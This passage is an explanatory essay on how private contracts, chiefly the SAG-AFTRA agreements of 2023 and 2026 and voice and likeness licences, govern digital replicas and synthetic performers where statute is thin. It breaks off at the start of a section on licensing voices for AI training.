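# Private contracts as a substitute for statute in governing AI

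## How a contract can take the place of a law

Where legislatures have set no rules for artificial intelligence (AI), the people who build AI systems, buy them or work alongside them use private contracts to settle what each of them may do. An early example comes from Hollywood. In 2023, a film studio could scan an actor and make a digital replica, which is a digitally made copy of a real person's voice or likeness, used to portray that person in material they did not perform. The studio then faced few legal limits on how it used the replica.

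During the pandemic, the crew of the Disney+ series *WandaVision* sent Alexandria Rubalcaba, a background actor, to a trailer where cameras recorded her face and body for about 15 minutes while someone told her to look scared, then surprised. She said nobody told her whether her digital replica would ever appear on screen. Her account appears in Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), a story by the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn. Disney did not comment, so the only account of her scan is her own. Five background actors told Allyn that scans had caught them off guard and that they feared retaliation if they pushed back. Most had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

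When the actors went on strike that July, the two sides disagreed about what the studios were asking for. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), a bulletin from the actors' union, described an offer to scan an extra, pay for half a day's work and use the likeness for any purpose forever. The union's chief negotiator said "one day's pay" in remarks that SAG-AFTRA also published. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), called the claim false. It said its proposal let a company use the replica only in the film that had hired the extra, and that any other use needed the extra's consent and a further payment. Allyn describes a narrower gap than either side's rhetoric did, in which the studios wanted to ask a background actor for permission once, after hiring, and the union wanted to bargain over each use. AI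 was still the main sticking point in November, when the union turned down the studios' "last, best, and final" offer (Confino, 2023).

All of this was an argument about the wording of a contract. It mattered so much because the law underneath was thin.

### The right of publicity in 2023

The closest thing to a legal rule was the right of publicity, a right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. A federal appeals court coined the term in 1953, and a majority of U.S. states now recognise the right in some form. It is mostly state law, so what it covers varies widely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) surveyed these laws in July 2024, when most of the 2023 rules were still in force, and found no such right in four states (Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina). Arizona's statute protects soldiers, and Texas's protects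 the dead. Some states do not protect voices, or protect only well-known ones.

Actors had weaker legal protection after death. Twenty-seven states let the right of publicity outlast its owner, for periods from 20 years in Virginia to 100 in Indiana, or indefinitely in Tennessee if someone keeps using it commercially. In the other states, heirs had no right of publicity they could use to stop a studio from digitally recreating a dead actor.

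For film actors, the larger gap was that publicity laws typically apply to advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses, which usually don't include dramas. Some states write the exception into the statute. Ohio's exempts any "audiovisual work", along with literary, dramatic and musical works. Where the statute has no such exception, courts weigh the claim against the constitutional protection of speech, and the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, whom the Copyright Office quotes, has counted at least five different tests for doing so. An extra who found her replica in the background of someone else's series would have had trouble predicting whether she had a case.

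New York and Louisiana had gone further by passing laws aimed at replicas in scripted productions. New York's law covers only deceased performers, and Louisiana's covers only living professional performers.

Federal law added little protection for actors. Copyright protects works of authorship, which a face or voice is not, so copying an actor's voice alone does not infringe copyright. The studio was in a better position. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the union's guide for its members, answers the question of who owns a replica by conceding that the employer legally owns all the material created from an actor's work on a film.

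Even where the right of publicity applied, a performer could sign it away. Performers' contracts commonly let the producer use the performer's name, image and voice, and the Copyright Office notes that some of these grants are exclusive and last forever. By 2023 some background actors had found that the fine print of their work vouchers permitted the use of their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA maintained that such language was void, but admitted that it had no arbitration ruling to prove it. So contracts written by the studios already governed digital replicas before the strike.

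### What a statute does and what a contract does

A statute binds everyone within its reach, including people who object to it, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A legislature passes a statute in public, voters can remove the legislators, and the state enforces the statute through agencies and courts. The parties to a contract usually draft it in private and can rewrite it whenever they all agree. If one party breaks it, another has to notice, decide to complain and pay for the complaint.

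In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private arbitration agreement did not block a federal agency's lawsuit. The restaurant chain required its employees to take any employment dispute to private arbitration. It fired one of them, Eric Baker, after he had a seizure, and he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law and sued the company. The State Bar of Michigan gives two reasons the company lost. The agency had never signed the agreement, and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The statute also gave the agency its own power to bring the claim. Baker's agreement could therefore limit his own actions but not the government's. When a rule exists only in a contract, no agency has a separate statutory power to enforce it.

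A few terms from contract law recur in arguments about AI agreements. Suppose a voice actor licenses a replica of her voice to a game company for one game.

Privity is the rule that, with some exceptions, only the parties to a contract are bound by it or can sue on it. If a player extracts an actor's voice from a game and puts it into a pornographic clip, her contract with the game company gives her no claim against the player, who promised her nothing. USLegal's *Privity of Contract Law and Legal Definition* notes that modern law has relaxed the rule, for instance for a third party whom the contract was meant to benefit. An outsider can also be liable in some cases. In English law, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence*, anyone who intentionally or recklessly induces someone to break a contract commits a wrong. A rival studio that paid the game company to hand over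 the voice files in breach of her contract could therefore be liable to the actor.

Suppose an actor's contract lets a game company use a replica of her voice in "one game." If the company also uses the replica in the sequel, it commits a breach, which is a failure to do what the contract requires. A court could award the actor damages, which are money to make up for her loss, perhaps the fee she could have charged for the sequel. It could also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as taking her voice out of the sequel before it goes on sale. If the contract calls for arbitration, a private adjudicator whom the contract names or provides for makes a binding decision in place of a court, for example on whether "one game" includes the expansion pack.

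In a standard-form contract, one side drafts the terms and offers them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. According to NJLLA's *Legalease Today* (2007), a law librarians' glossary, the other side is the weaker party and usually a consumer. An everyday AI example is clicking "accept" on a chatbot's terms of service. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on using AI to interpret contracts, observes that it is odd to ask what the parties to a consumer contract bargained for, since they made it "without bargaining or reading".

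The rules on privity and damages can together leave a loss uncompensated. English lawyers call this a "black hole". Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklist* describes it as the case where the person who suffers the loss cannot sue and the person who can sue has lost next to nothing. English courts and a 1999 statute have provided remedies in some of these cases. The same problem can easily arise with AI. For example, a supplier may forbid its customers to make sexual images of real people, and a customer may make one anyway. The woman in the picture is not a party to the supplier's terms, and the supplier, which could sue, has suffered little loss that a court could value in money.

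### How a union agreement differs

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets terms for all the workers it covers, so for them it works somewhat like a statute. The actors ended their strike after 118 days and ratified the new agreement on 5 December 2023 with 78 percent in favour, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*. Actors who voted against it work under the same terms as everyone else, and so does an actor who takes a first job the following year. A performer can still negotiate better terms individually. The agreement binds only employers that have signed it, called signatories. The union said it did not seek a complete ban on AI partly because it cannot control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship.

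The other difference is how the parties reach the agreement. In an ordinary negotiation either side can refuse to talk, but US labour law requires an employer to bargain once its workers have chosen a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that polices bargaining, lists the employer's duties in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. The employer must meet the union at reasonable times, hand over relevant information, and sign whatever the two sides agree. It may not deal directly with the workers instead of the union, or change the agreement without the union's consent. It does not have to give way, however, and if talks reach a genuine impasse it may put into effect terms it had already offered.

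The duty also covers only some subjects. The National Labor Relations Act requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Most other lawful subjects are permissive, meaning that the parties may discuss them if both are willing. Illegal subjects, such as a right to fire people for union activity, cannot be included at all. The U.S. Supreme Court drew the line between mandatory and permissive subjects in the *Borg-Warner* case of 1958, holding that outside the statutory phrase each party "is free to bargain or not to bargain". Clean Slate for Worker Power's *Mandatory Subjects of Bargaining* (2022) points out that neither the Act nor its legislative history makes this distinction, and that Congress seems to have wanted a broad duty.

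Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* explains that a party breaks the law if it pushes a permissive demand to impasse, even if it acted in good faith. The NLRB applies the same limit to unions, so a union can lawfully hold out over pay for as long as its members will stand it, but not over a matter that turns out to be permissive.

SAG-AFTRA told its members that some uses of AI are mandatory subjects of bargaining and others are not, and that nobody is sure where the line is. The closest precedent for replacing actors with AI may be the 1964 *Fibreboard* case, in which an employer replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mandatory subject because the contractor's workers did the same work under similar conditions. Replacing a human extra with a digital one looks much like that. Allyn reported that Apple once used digital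 doubles of 20 background actors to fill a stadium with what looked like 26,000 people.

But the contractor in *Fibreboard* supplied other human workers, and a producer could reply that creating a crowd by computer is a decision about how to make films, not about who staffs them. The NLRB says employers need not bargain over changes in the "scope and direction" of the business, though they must still bargain over how those changes affect their workers. It also warns that deciding which changes fall into that category can be a hard legal question. The union has the better argument when a replica does a job that an actor would otherwise have done that day. Its argument is weaker when AI models are trained on old performances, because the actor finished that work long ago.

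### Three instruments and four views

Three kinds of contract now set rules for AI: union agreements, licences and acceptable-use policies. In a licence, a person or company sells permission to use something it controls, such as a voice, a face or a fictional character. An acceptable-use policy is the part of a supplier's terms of service that lists what customers may not do with an AI system. Developers that let others download a model attach similar limits in a model licence. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined fourteen documents containing the terms for nine AI coding tools, and treated them all as binding rules about who owns the output and who is responsible for it.

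States have meanwhile passed more laws on AI. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, according to a count cited by the Copyright Office, and the six deepfake bills that passed dealt with pornography and politics. In 2025 they introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Contracts on AI now often supplement a statute or operate under one, and the dispute is about how much of the governing should be left to them.

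One view is that union agreements are the contracts best suited to take the place of a law. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that collective bargaining can turn abstract rights into enforceable workplace rules, and that individual workers rarely have the expertise or power to challenge a complex AI system alone.

Supporters of licensing would rather let each person sell permission on their own terms. The talent agency WME told the Copyright Office that it had already arranged such deals, including one to license Snoop Dogg's voice to an app.

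Gantt (2026) takes a third view in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* and warns against relying on suppliers' own restrictions. Gantt objects that no voter chose the company that writes them, that new management could quietly revise them, and that they weaken the pressure for legislation.

The fourth approach would have statutes govern the contracts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes one version, in which regulation sets minimum rights and bargaining turns them into rules for a particular occupation or workplace.

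## The case for union agreements: the actors' AI terms of 2023 and 2026

Supporters of union agreements argue that the actors' union and the studios are better placed than legislators to write rules on AI. A legislator drafting a law on digital replicas has to cover every industry at once and usually knows little about how a film set runs. The union and the studios already share a detailed pay system, with separate rates for daily, weekly and background work, and they can attach an AI rule to whichever part the technology affects. For example, a statute might entitle actors to fair pay for a replica, while the 2023 agreement has a formula for calculating the amount.

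The union argues that the parties can also revise their rules sooner. In *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), a bulletin for members who voice cartoons, SAG-AFTRA described regular meetings with producers about AI and said it would not "simply wait for the contract cycle to conclude" before making adjustments.

The main film and television contract gives some idea of how quickly a union agreement can be renegotiated. The terms that ended the 2023 strike expired on 30 June 2026. According to the studios, in AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), talks on the next agreement ran from 9 February to 15 March and from 27 April to 2 May, about six weeks in total. Members approved the result on 4 June, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), a notice for low-budget film-makers, and it took effect on 1 July. Legislatures sometimes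 act that fast, but most statutes never expire, whereas an expiring contract forces both sides to negotiate again by a known date.

Negotiators can also reuse a successful clause in other contracts. SAG-AFTRA (2024) extended the film agreement's categories of replica to its Network Code, which covers programmes such as talk shows and soap operas. The categories apply to performers hired under the Code from July 2024.

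These agreements can't always adapt quickly, though, because between renewals either side can only ask the other to accept a change. The 2023 agreement lasted a little over two and a half years, and its replacement lasts four.

### What counts as a replica

The AI terms in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) fill about sixteen pages and define two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an employment-based digital replica in connection with an actor's job on a film, with her physical participation. An independently created digital replica gives the clear impression of a recognisable real actor and plays a character in a film on which she has no job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) gives the example of a replica that an actor already owns and licenses to a producer.

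A replica's category does not change. If a studio made a replica for one film, it is still employment-based when the studio wants to use it in another, so the studio cannot get easier terms by waiting.

The agreement exempts some older uses of digital doubles from its rules on replicas. Producers may still use them for action that would seriously endanger a person, and for characters nobody could recognise, such as someone in a mask.

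Suppose that in autumn 2025 a studio hires Ruth Pell, an invented actor, to play a harbour pilot for one day. The minimum daily rate for a day performer was then $1,246, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026).

### Notice and consent

The studio wants a digital copy of Ruth in case the script changes. It must give her 48 hours' notice of the scan. If it hires her less than 48 hours before the scan, it must tell her at the time of hiring, so an actor hired the evening before would get only an evening's notice.

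The studio also needs her consent to the scan. That consent must be "clear and conspicuous" and carry its own signature or initials. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that a paragraph in bold type is not enough unless the actor signs it separately. Under these terms, the *WandaVision* crew would have had to warn Alexandria Rubalcaba and get her signature before sending her to the trailer.

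Ruth can refuse to be scanned, but the producer can then refuse to hire her. The union admits this in the same bulletin, adding that producers also made scans a condition of work before 2023 but were "less open about it". So the clause helps Ruth know about the scan more than it helps her refuse it. An actor with other offers can use the information to turn the job down, but one who needs the day's pay will probably sign.

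The studio must pay an actor for the time it takes to scan her. If it scans her on a day she films, the scan counts as part of her working day. If it scans her on a separate day, she gets a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a session of up to four hours if the studio chose the date to suit her schedule.

Even after Ruth agrees to a scan, the studio needs her separate consent to use the replica in new material, and that consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. She may sign both consents when she takes the job, which is when the producer can most easily drop her for refusing.

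The agreement does not define "reasonably specific". A description stating that Ruth's replica will steer the boat through the storm in four named scenes, with no new dialogue, would presumably qualify, while one allowing "any use in connection with the picture" presumably would not. When members asked whether the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions, SAG-AFTRA answered that there was enough legal precedent for an arbitrator to insist on a specific one. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and the agreement's wording would not stop an arbitrator from accepting a vaguer description.

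The studio can make some changes without consent. It can alter Ruth's footage if the result "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It can also do ordinary post-production work, which covers a long list of tasks. Many are routine, such as reducing noise or adjusting wardrobe and timing. But the list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue" and changes for a particular market, such as cutting talk of a plane crash from the airline version. In the 2023 agreement, the list also included matching an actor's lips and voice to a foreign language.

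### Three days' work by a replica

Suppose the director adds a storm after Ruth has gone home, and the studio uses her digital replica in scenes that would have taken her three days to film. The studio then owes her three days' pay. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith, using "objective criteria". The estimate ignores overtime, meal breaks and rest periods, so Ruth may earn less than she would have for three actual days on set.

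| What the studio pays Ruth for | Days | Minimum pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on set | 1 | $1,246 |
| Scan on a separate day | 1 | $1,246 |
| Scenes her replica performs | 3 | $3,738 |
| Total, before residuals | 5 | $6,230 |

She also earns residuals on the storm scenes, as if she had acted them herself. Residuals are the further payments actors receive when a film goes to new outlets such as television.

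If the studio had hired Ruth for the week, the minimum would have been $4,326. Under the agreement's formula, the replica therefore saves the studio nothing on her wages at minimum rates, though it may save a good deal on the crew, the boat and the water tank. This is good evidence that negotiators can write more exact rules than legislators. The negotiators knew that a studio might hire an actor for one day and use her replica for the rest of the week, and the agreement includes almost that case as an example.

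Better-paid actors get less from the formula. A producer owes nothing extra when the actor's existing deal would have covered the additional days. In the agreement's example, a performer in a major role on an hour-long television episode works three days, and her replica does the equivalent of three more. Her guaranteed fee is worth eight days at slightly above the day rate, so it already covers all six. Performers on the agreement's Schedule F, who earn a large flat fee for a film, get no extra payment either.

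An actor also gets no extra pay if her replica appears in a scene that she performed in person. The agreement gives the example of a studio that films an actor in the front seat of a car and then uses her replica to move her to the back. The exception also covers much larger uses, such as a second leading role in the same scene. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, the lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto cites the 2020 comedy *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen plays two characters. If one of them had been a replica acting opposite the real Rogen, the producer would have owed nothing more for it.

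### The sequel

In spring 2027 the studio makes a sequel and wants to use Ruth's replica without having her perform. It has to describe the new use to her, get a new signature and bargain over a separate fee. It could not have collected this consent when it first hired her. These requirements rule out the deal the union said it was fighting in 2023, a single payment for permanent use.

Films that a studio plans as a set are an exception. If the studio had hired Ruth for the first part of a trilogy, identified the other two films and described what her replica would do in each, she could have consented to all three at the start. Her consent would hold for a later film only if the studio also employed her on it, or if she had died before production began.

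Bargaining over the sequel starts from a floor, in this case the minimum for a day performer, which rose to $1,283 in July 2026, plus any residuals. The clause does not repeat the formula for counting production days, so Ruth's agent and the studio could disagree about how many days' pay the floor includes.

Ruth has more bargaining power over the sequel than she had over the scan. She could have lost the original job by refusing to be scanned, but now she would lose only the sequel. The studio owns the replica but cannot use it without her consent.

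### Death and free speech

Any consent Ruth gave continues after her death unless she explicitly limited it. If the studio needs a new consent, it must ask her authorised representative, usually her estate. If nobody can identify or find a representative, the union decides.

SAG-AFTRA presents this as a gain, and for many actors it is one, because publicity laws do little to stop a film from recreating the dead. The union also promised that, before taking any action itself, it would check that the producer had tried all reasonable ways to find the representative. However, the drafting is weak where it sends the studio to whoever represents the dead performer's exclusive rights "as determined by applicable law", because in a state where those rights end at death, it is unclear who that would be.

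A contract can restrict speech more than a statute can. The First Amendment limits what a legislature can forbid a film-maker to show, but a studio can promise to do less than the law allows. The studios did so in 2023, when they agreed to terms with no First Amendment exception for employment-based replicas. An actor can therefore stop a studio from using her employment-based replica in an ordinary drama, the kind of work that publicity laws tend to exempt.

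The studios kept the First Amendment exception for independently created replicas. A producer needs no consent if the First Amendment protects the use, and the agreement lists comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. For a parody, a sketch show could put a famous actor's face on a pompous starship captain without the actor's consent. An arbitrator would decide whether a less obvious joke qualifies, using the same unsettled case law that makes right-of-publicity lawsuits hard to predict.

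The definition has another gap. It covers an independently created replica only if the replica appears as a character "and not as the natural performer", so a digital replica of Ruth Pell that appears as Ruth Pell in a film about her career falls outside the clause.

### Background actors

Background actors have their own version of the rules, but the notice and separate signature work the same way. A studio that scans an extra on a day she is not otherwise working owes her a full day's pay, which was $224 in the year to June 2026.

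Extras did better than actors with larger parts in one respect. A studio that wants to use an extra's replica in another film must get a new consent, and it cannot get that consent when it hires her. The exception for trilogies does not apply to extras. The union had wanted to bargain over each use of an extra's replica, and it largely got what it wanted for other films.

The pay terms are weaker. If the studio uses an extra's replica in a principal role, it owes her a principal performer's minimum for each day the part would have taken, plus residuals. But the agreement sets no fee for using her replica as an extra in the film she was hired for. Members noticed this and asked the union about scenes that take several days to film.

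SAG-AFTRA replied that producers cannot use a replica to avoid hiring the person. For example, a studio that would have needed an extra for a week cannot scan her on Monday and use her replica for the remaining days. Studios also cannot use replicas to replace the union extras whom the agreement requires for a scene. The agreement caps the number of required extras, and above that cap the rule does not protect people whom the studio never scanned and might otherwise have hired. The section also exempts "tiling", in which a studio repeats footage of the same people to make a crowd look larger.

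So the agreement protects extras from being scanned without notice and from having their digital replicas reused without consent. It does much less to preserve jobs, because a producer can still create most of a stadium crowd by computer.

### Synthetic performers in 2023

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but is not recognisable as any real actor. Under the 2023 definition, no human voices the character and the producer has hired no actor for the part. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) told union members that a character resembling a real actor is a replica, and the replica terms apply to it.

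Those terms depend on the consent of the person copied, and a synthetic performer has no such person, so the negotiators gave a right to the union instead. If a producer uses a synthetic performer in a human role that a union actor would otherwise have filled, it must notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". Consideration means something of value given in return, and "if any" allows for none. The union could not veto the character. Non-human characters, which studios have long made without actors, are exempt.

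In one odd case an individual actor does have to consent. A producer must get an actor's permission and bargain with her if it puts her name and one of her facial features, such as her eyes, into the prompt for an AI system, and that feature is recognisable in the resulting character. If the prompt describes her eyes without naming her, the producer has neither duty, unless the whole face is recognisable enough to count as a replica.

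The clause divided the union's own side. Justine Bateman, an actor and film-maker who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI during the talks, objected that synthetic performers would put film crews out of work too, since a production with no human actors needs no set (Axios, *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract*). SAG-AFTRA answered that if the clause had been left out, companies could have replaced actors without asking anyone. Both points seem right. The union gained a say it had not had before by signing a contract that treated synthetic performers as something a producer may use.

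### What changed in 2026

By the time the agreement came up for renewal, new technology had made one of its definitions outdated. The agreement defined an employment-based replica as one made with the actor's "physical participation", which in practice meant a scan, but producers could now build a replica from footage they had already shot for the film.

If a studio had done this to Ruth, its lawyers could have argued that her replica was not employment-based, since she never took part in making it. It would not have been independently created either, since she had a job on the film. The 2026 terms close this gap. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a summary for actors' agencies, says that a replica made without a scan now counts as employment-based, with the same protections. This change is the best example of the union's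 argument about revision, but it also shows the delay, because an actor whom a studio copied this way in 2025 had to rely on a disputed reading of the older text.

The word "scripted" had caused a similar problem. A studio needs no consent for changes that leave a scene substantially as scripted, but the 2023 text did not specify which script. A producer could film Ruth steering calmly into port, rewrite the scene so that she panics, alter her face to match, and claim that the new script made her consent unnecessary. The 2026 terms count only a script that the producer gave her on or before the last day she performed the scene.

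The 2023 terms let producers use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without the actor's consent. The new agreement requires consent for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, a year into its term.

Independently created replicas now have a minimum price. In 2023 the actor and the producer could agree on any fee, as long as the producer paid pension and health contributions on it. Suppose Ruth commissions her own replica and licenses it to a second studio for a cameo. The studio must now pay at least the day rate, and residuals if a human actor would have earned them for the same performance. A famous actor would have got more anyway, but the minimum helps actors with little bargaining power. It also stops producers from using cheap licensed replicas to undercut the actors they would otherwise hire.

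Several new clauses cover replicas after the studio has made them. The 2023 agreement did not address storage, although the union already had storage terms in a contract with Replica Studios, an AI voice company. In its 2024 bulletin, SAG-AFTRA could only point members to state laws on personal data. Producers must now limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent theft and copying.

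Selling a replica raised the problem of privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If Ruth's studio sells its film library, the buyer gets her replica but may not have signed the actors' agreement. In 2024 the union told members that the obligations go with the replica, though it conceded in its longer guide that bankruptcy law might make exceptions. Since July 2026 the original producer has remained responsible for the replica after a sale. It can pass on that responsibility only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow the replica rules, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to answer and may not refuse unreasonably.

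This is a neat way to keep a contract attached to property when the property is sold. It will work least well when a studio sells its replicas because it has run out of money, since the studio's continuing responsibility is worth little to an actor if the studio cannot pay.

The strike clause protects the union's main source of pressure, because a strike puts little pressure on a studio that can carry on with the actors' replicas. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike, but only in the ways the actor had already agreed to. If Ruth had signed for the storm scenes in May and the union had struck in June, the studio could have made them with her replica. The strike clause now forbids this where the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

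Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. They do not have to give the reason unless asked, so an actor has to know that she can ask. Another clause bars producers from using fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security systems on set. A separate clause bars them from using a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sex.

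The union won less on the use of performances to train AI models. In the 2023 agreement, the studios promised only to hold meetings, some of them to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for using old performances to train systems that create synthetic performers. In 2026 they agreed to notify the union in writing when an outside company pays them to license performances for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence and whether actors should share in the payment.

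The union cannot block the licence, and nothing guarantees the actors a share. The clause does not require a studio to notify anyone when it trains its own model on its own films or licenses films to an affiliated company. Notice is still useful, because a union that does not know about a licence cannot ask for a share. But on training, the actors' agreement is closer to a duty to inform than to a rule about what studios may do.

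### The "significant additional value" test

The most debated part of the 2026 agreement concerns synthetic performers ("Synthetics" in the contract). Between the two rounds of talks, an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood drew public attention to them. The studios refused to pay a levy each time they used one, and the two sides agreed on a test instead.

Producers agreed to "a principle strongly favoring human performances". They also said they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The producer must show that the Synthetic adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed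 what an actor would have earned.

The union's argument relies heavily on comparing Synthetics with replicas of real actors. A producer might want a Synthetic to play a climber who falls into a collapsing glacier, arguing that no human could safely perform the fall. The union can answer that a replica of a human could. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sets out this reasoning in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, an article in the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap. He sees "very little distinction" between what replicas and Synthetics can do. If he is right, danger and physical impossibility are not good reasons to choose the Synthetic. A replica also requires the consent of a real actor, whom the producer may have to pay.

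Crabtree-Ireland accepts that some films might qualify, perhaps because the character is artificial. A film about an AI-generated pop star could reasonably cast an AI-generated performer.

The obvious objection is that the test is vague. People involved in the talks told TheWrap that the two sides had not agreed on a definition, and it is unclear, for instance, whether a lower cost counts as value. A producer might argue that a Synthetic improves the film by freeing money for better effects. The union would reply that the test would then exclude almost nothing, since saving money is one of the main reasons to use Synthetics. An arbitrator could side with either. The phrase "do not intend" is also weaker than "will not", although the union can take violations to arbitration.

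The union replies that vagueness hurts the producer more. Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and arbitration to take roughly a month. During that month a producer has to book stages, locations and a crew without knowing whether an arbitrator will accept the Synthetic. Using a human actor or a replica carries no such risk. He told members who felt uncertain about AI that the companies probably felt the same, and that the companies' uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thinks the vagueness also helps because the two sides can work out what the phrase means on real projects and write something more concrete into the next contract.

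The reply is persuasive for a cautious studio making an expensive film, at least while there are no rulings, but less so over four years. Once an arbitrator approves a Synthetic, other producers will have an example to copy, and much of the uncertainty will disappear. The union also runs a risk, because losing an early case could fix the standard at a low level until 2030.

The studios may also have had few plans to use synthetic performers so far, leaving the test little to deter. Studio sources told TheWrap in 2026 that such use was still hypothetical for them, which was one reason they resisted firmer terms. If the studios keep casting humans, it will be hard to tell whether the test deterred them or they had no use for a Synthetic yet.

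## The case for licensing: selling permission to use a voice, face or character

A museum making an audio guide or a bank making a radio advert may also want an actor's voice, but the actors' film and television agreement sets no terms for either. Supporters of licensing want the actor and the buyer to agree on terms for each use directly.

They argue that a legislature can decide that copying a person's voice requires permission, but can't list every possible use in advance or work out what each one is worth. Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented actor from the harbour film, owns a replica of her voice. She might let the museum use it for $300, charge the bank $5,000 and turn down a betting company at any price. Another actor might accept the betting company's money and refuse the bank. Licences can accommodate both actors, whereas a statute with a standard fee would probably suit neither.

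Licensing also lets performers and companies agree on new uses without waiting for general rules. *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (gen-ai.news, November 2026) described a start-up that had licensed an actor's face for microdramas, which are very short serial episodes made for phones. The company trains a model on the actor's appearance and generates episodes without the actor on set. The studios' 2026 agreement has no special terms for microdramas. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the union may ask for talks once a studio makes them on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may publish advice for performers bargaining alone.

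Licensing also benefits buyers. An AI company with a signed licence knows what it may do with a voice, and it can assure its customers that the person whose voice they hear agreed to its use.

### The clauses that matter

These benefits depend on how well the parties draft the licence. A fairly complete example comes from Narrativ, an online platform where advertisers hire copies of performers' voices for audio adverts. SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with the company in August 2024, and the union's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains the procedure. A performer records a short sample, from which Narrativ builds the replica. She lists her minimum rates and any kinds of product she would rather not promote. An advertiser then sends her an offer with the product's name and the script. She can accept, refuse or ask for more money, and the advertiser cannot use the replica until she accepts.

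The scope clause lists what the buyer may do. If Ruth licensed her voice for "promotional purposes", the buyer could argue that this covered a radio advert, a talking toy and a politician's recorded phone calls. British actors have faced the same problem with "blanket consent" to replicas. Under a deal in November 2026, their contracts will limit a producer's permission to a specific project, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). Some American states now void the vaguest replica clauses.

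A licence also needs an end date. Without one, Ruth could license her voice for $2,000 at 24, become famous at 40 and find that the buyer can still use it at the old price.

Approving each use protects a performer from uses she did not foresee. She may have no objection to banks in general but still refuse a bank's script that mocks people in debt. But approval takes time, and it only works when there are few enough scripts for a person to read. The voice company ElevenLabs offers the actor Michael Caine's voice in its reading app, where it can narrate books, articles and PDFs, according to ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Adds Well-Known Voices to Its Iconic Marketplace*. Caine cannot review all of that text in advance, so a licence for this kind of product has to rely on lists of forbidden content and on the company's willingness to enforce them.

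Payment can be a lump sum or a fee for each use. A lump sum is reasonable for one advert that runs for six weeks, because both sides can estimate what it is worth. It is riskier for an open-ended licence, whose value depends on how AI develops, and the company usually knows more about that than the performer does. Narrativ's advertisers pay for each advert at a price the performer sets, though for union members the price cannot fall below the union minimum.

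A ban on training stops the company from training its general model on Ruth's recordings. Without the ban, her recordings might help the company sell other voices in competition with hers. She could not easily undo this, because deleting the recordings afterwards would not remove what the model had already learned from them. Narrativ may not train a foundational model on either the recordings or the replicas.

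A right to withdraw lets a performer leave if, for example, the company starts working for clients she dislikes. Advertisers can fairly object that they might lose the voice halfway through a campaign. A sensible compromise is to let her refuse new uses at any time but let adverts she has already approved finish their run.

Withdrawing gives a performer little protection unless the company also deletes her files, because it could otherwise reuse them or have them stolen. Narrativ must delete a performer's replica and all her recordings when she leaves. SAG-AFTRA's separate terms for AI audio adverts include a similar duty. Crabtree-Ireland told the union's members that producers must delete all copies of an actor's voice when the employment ends.

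### Selling a voice for training

Ethovox, a San Francisco company, wanted to buy permission to train a foundational voice model on people's speech, a use that Narrativ's terms forbid. Such a model is trained on many people's voices but sounds like none of them, and developers can build copies of particular voices on top of it.

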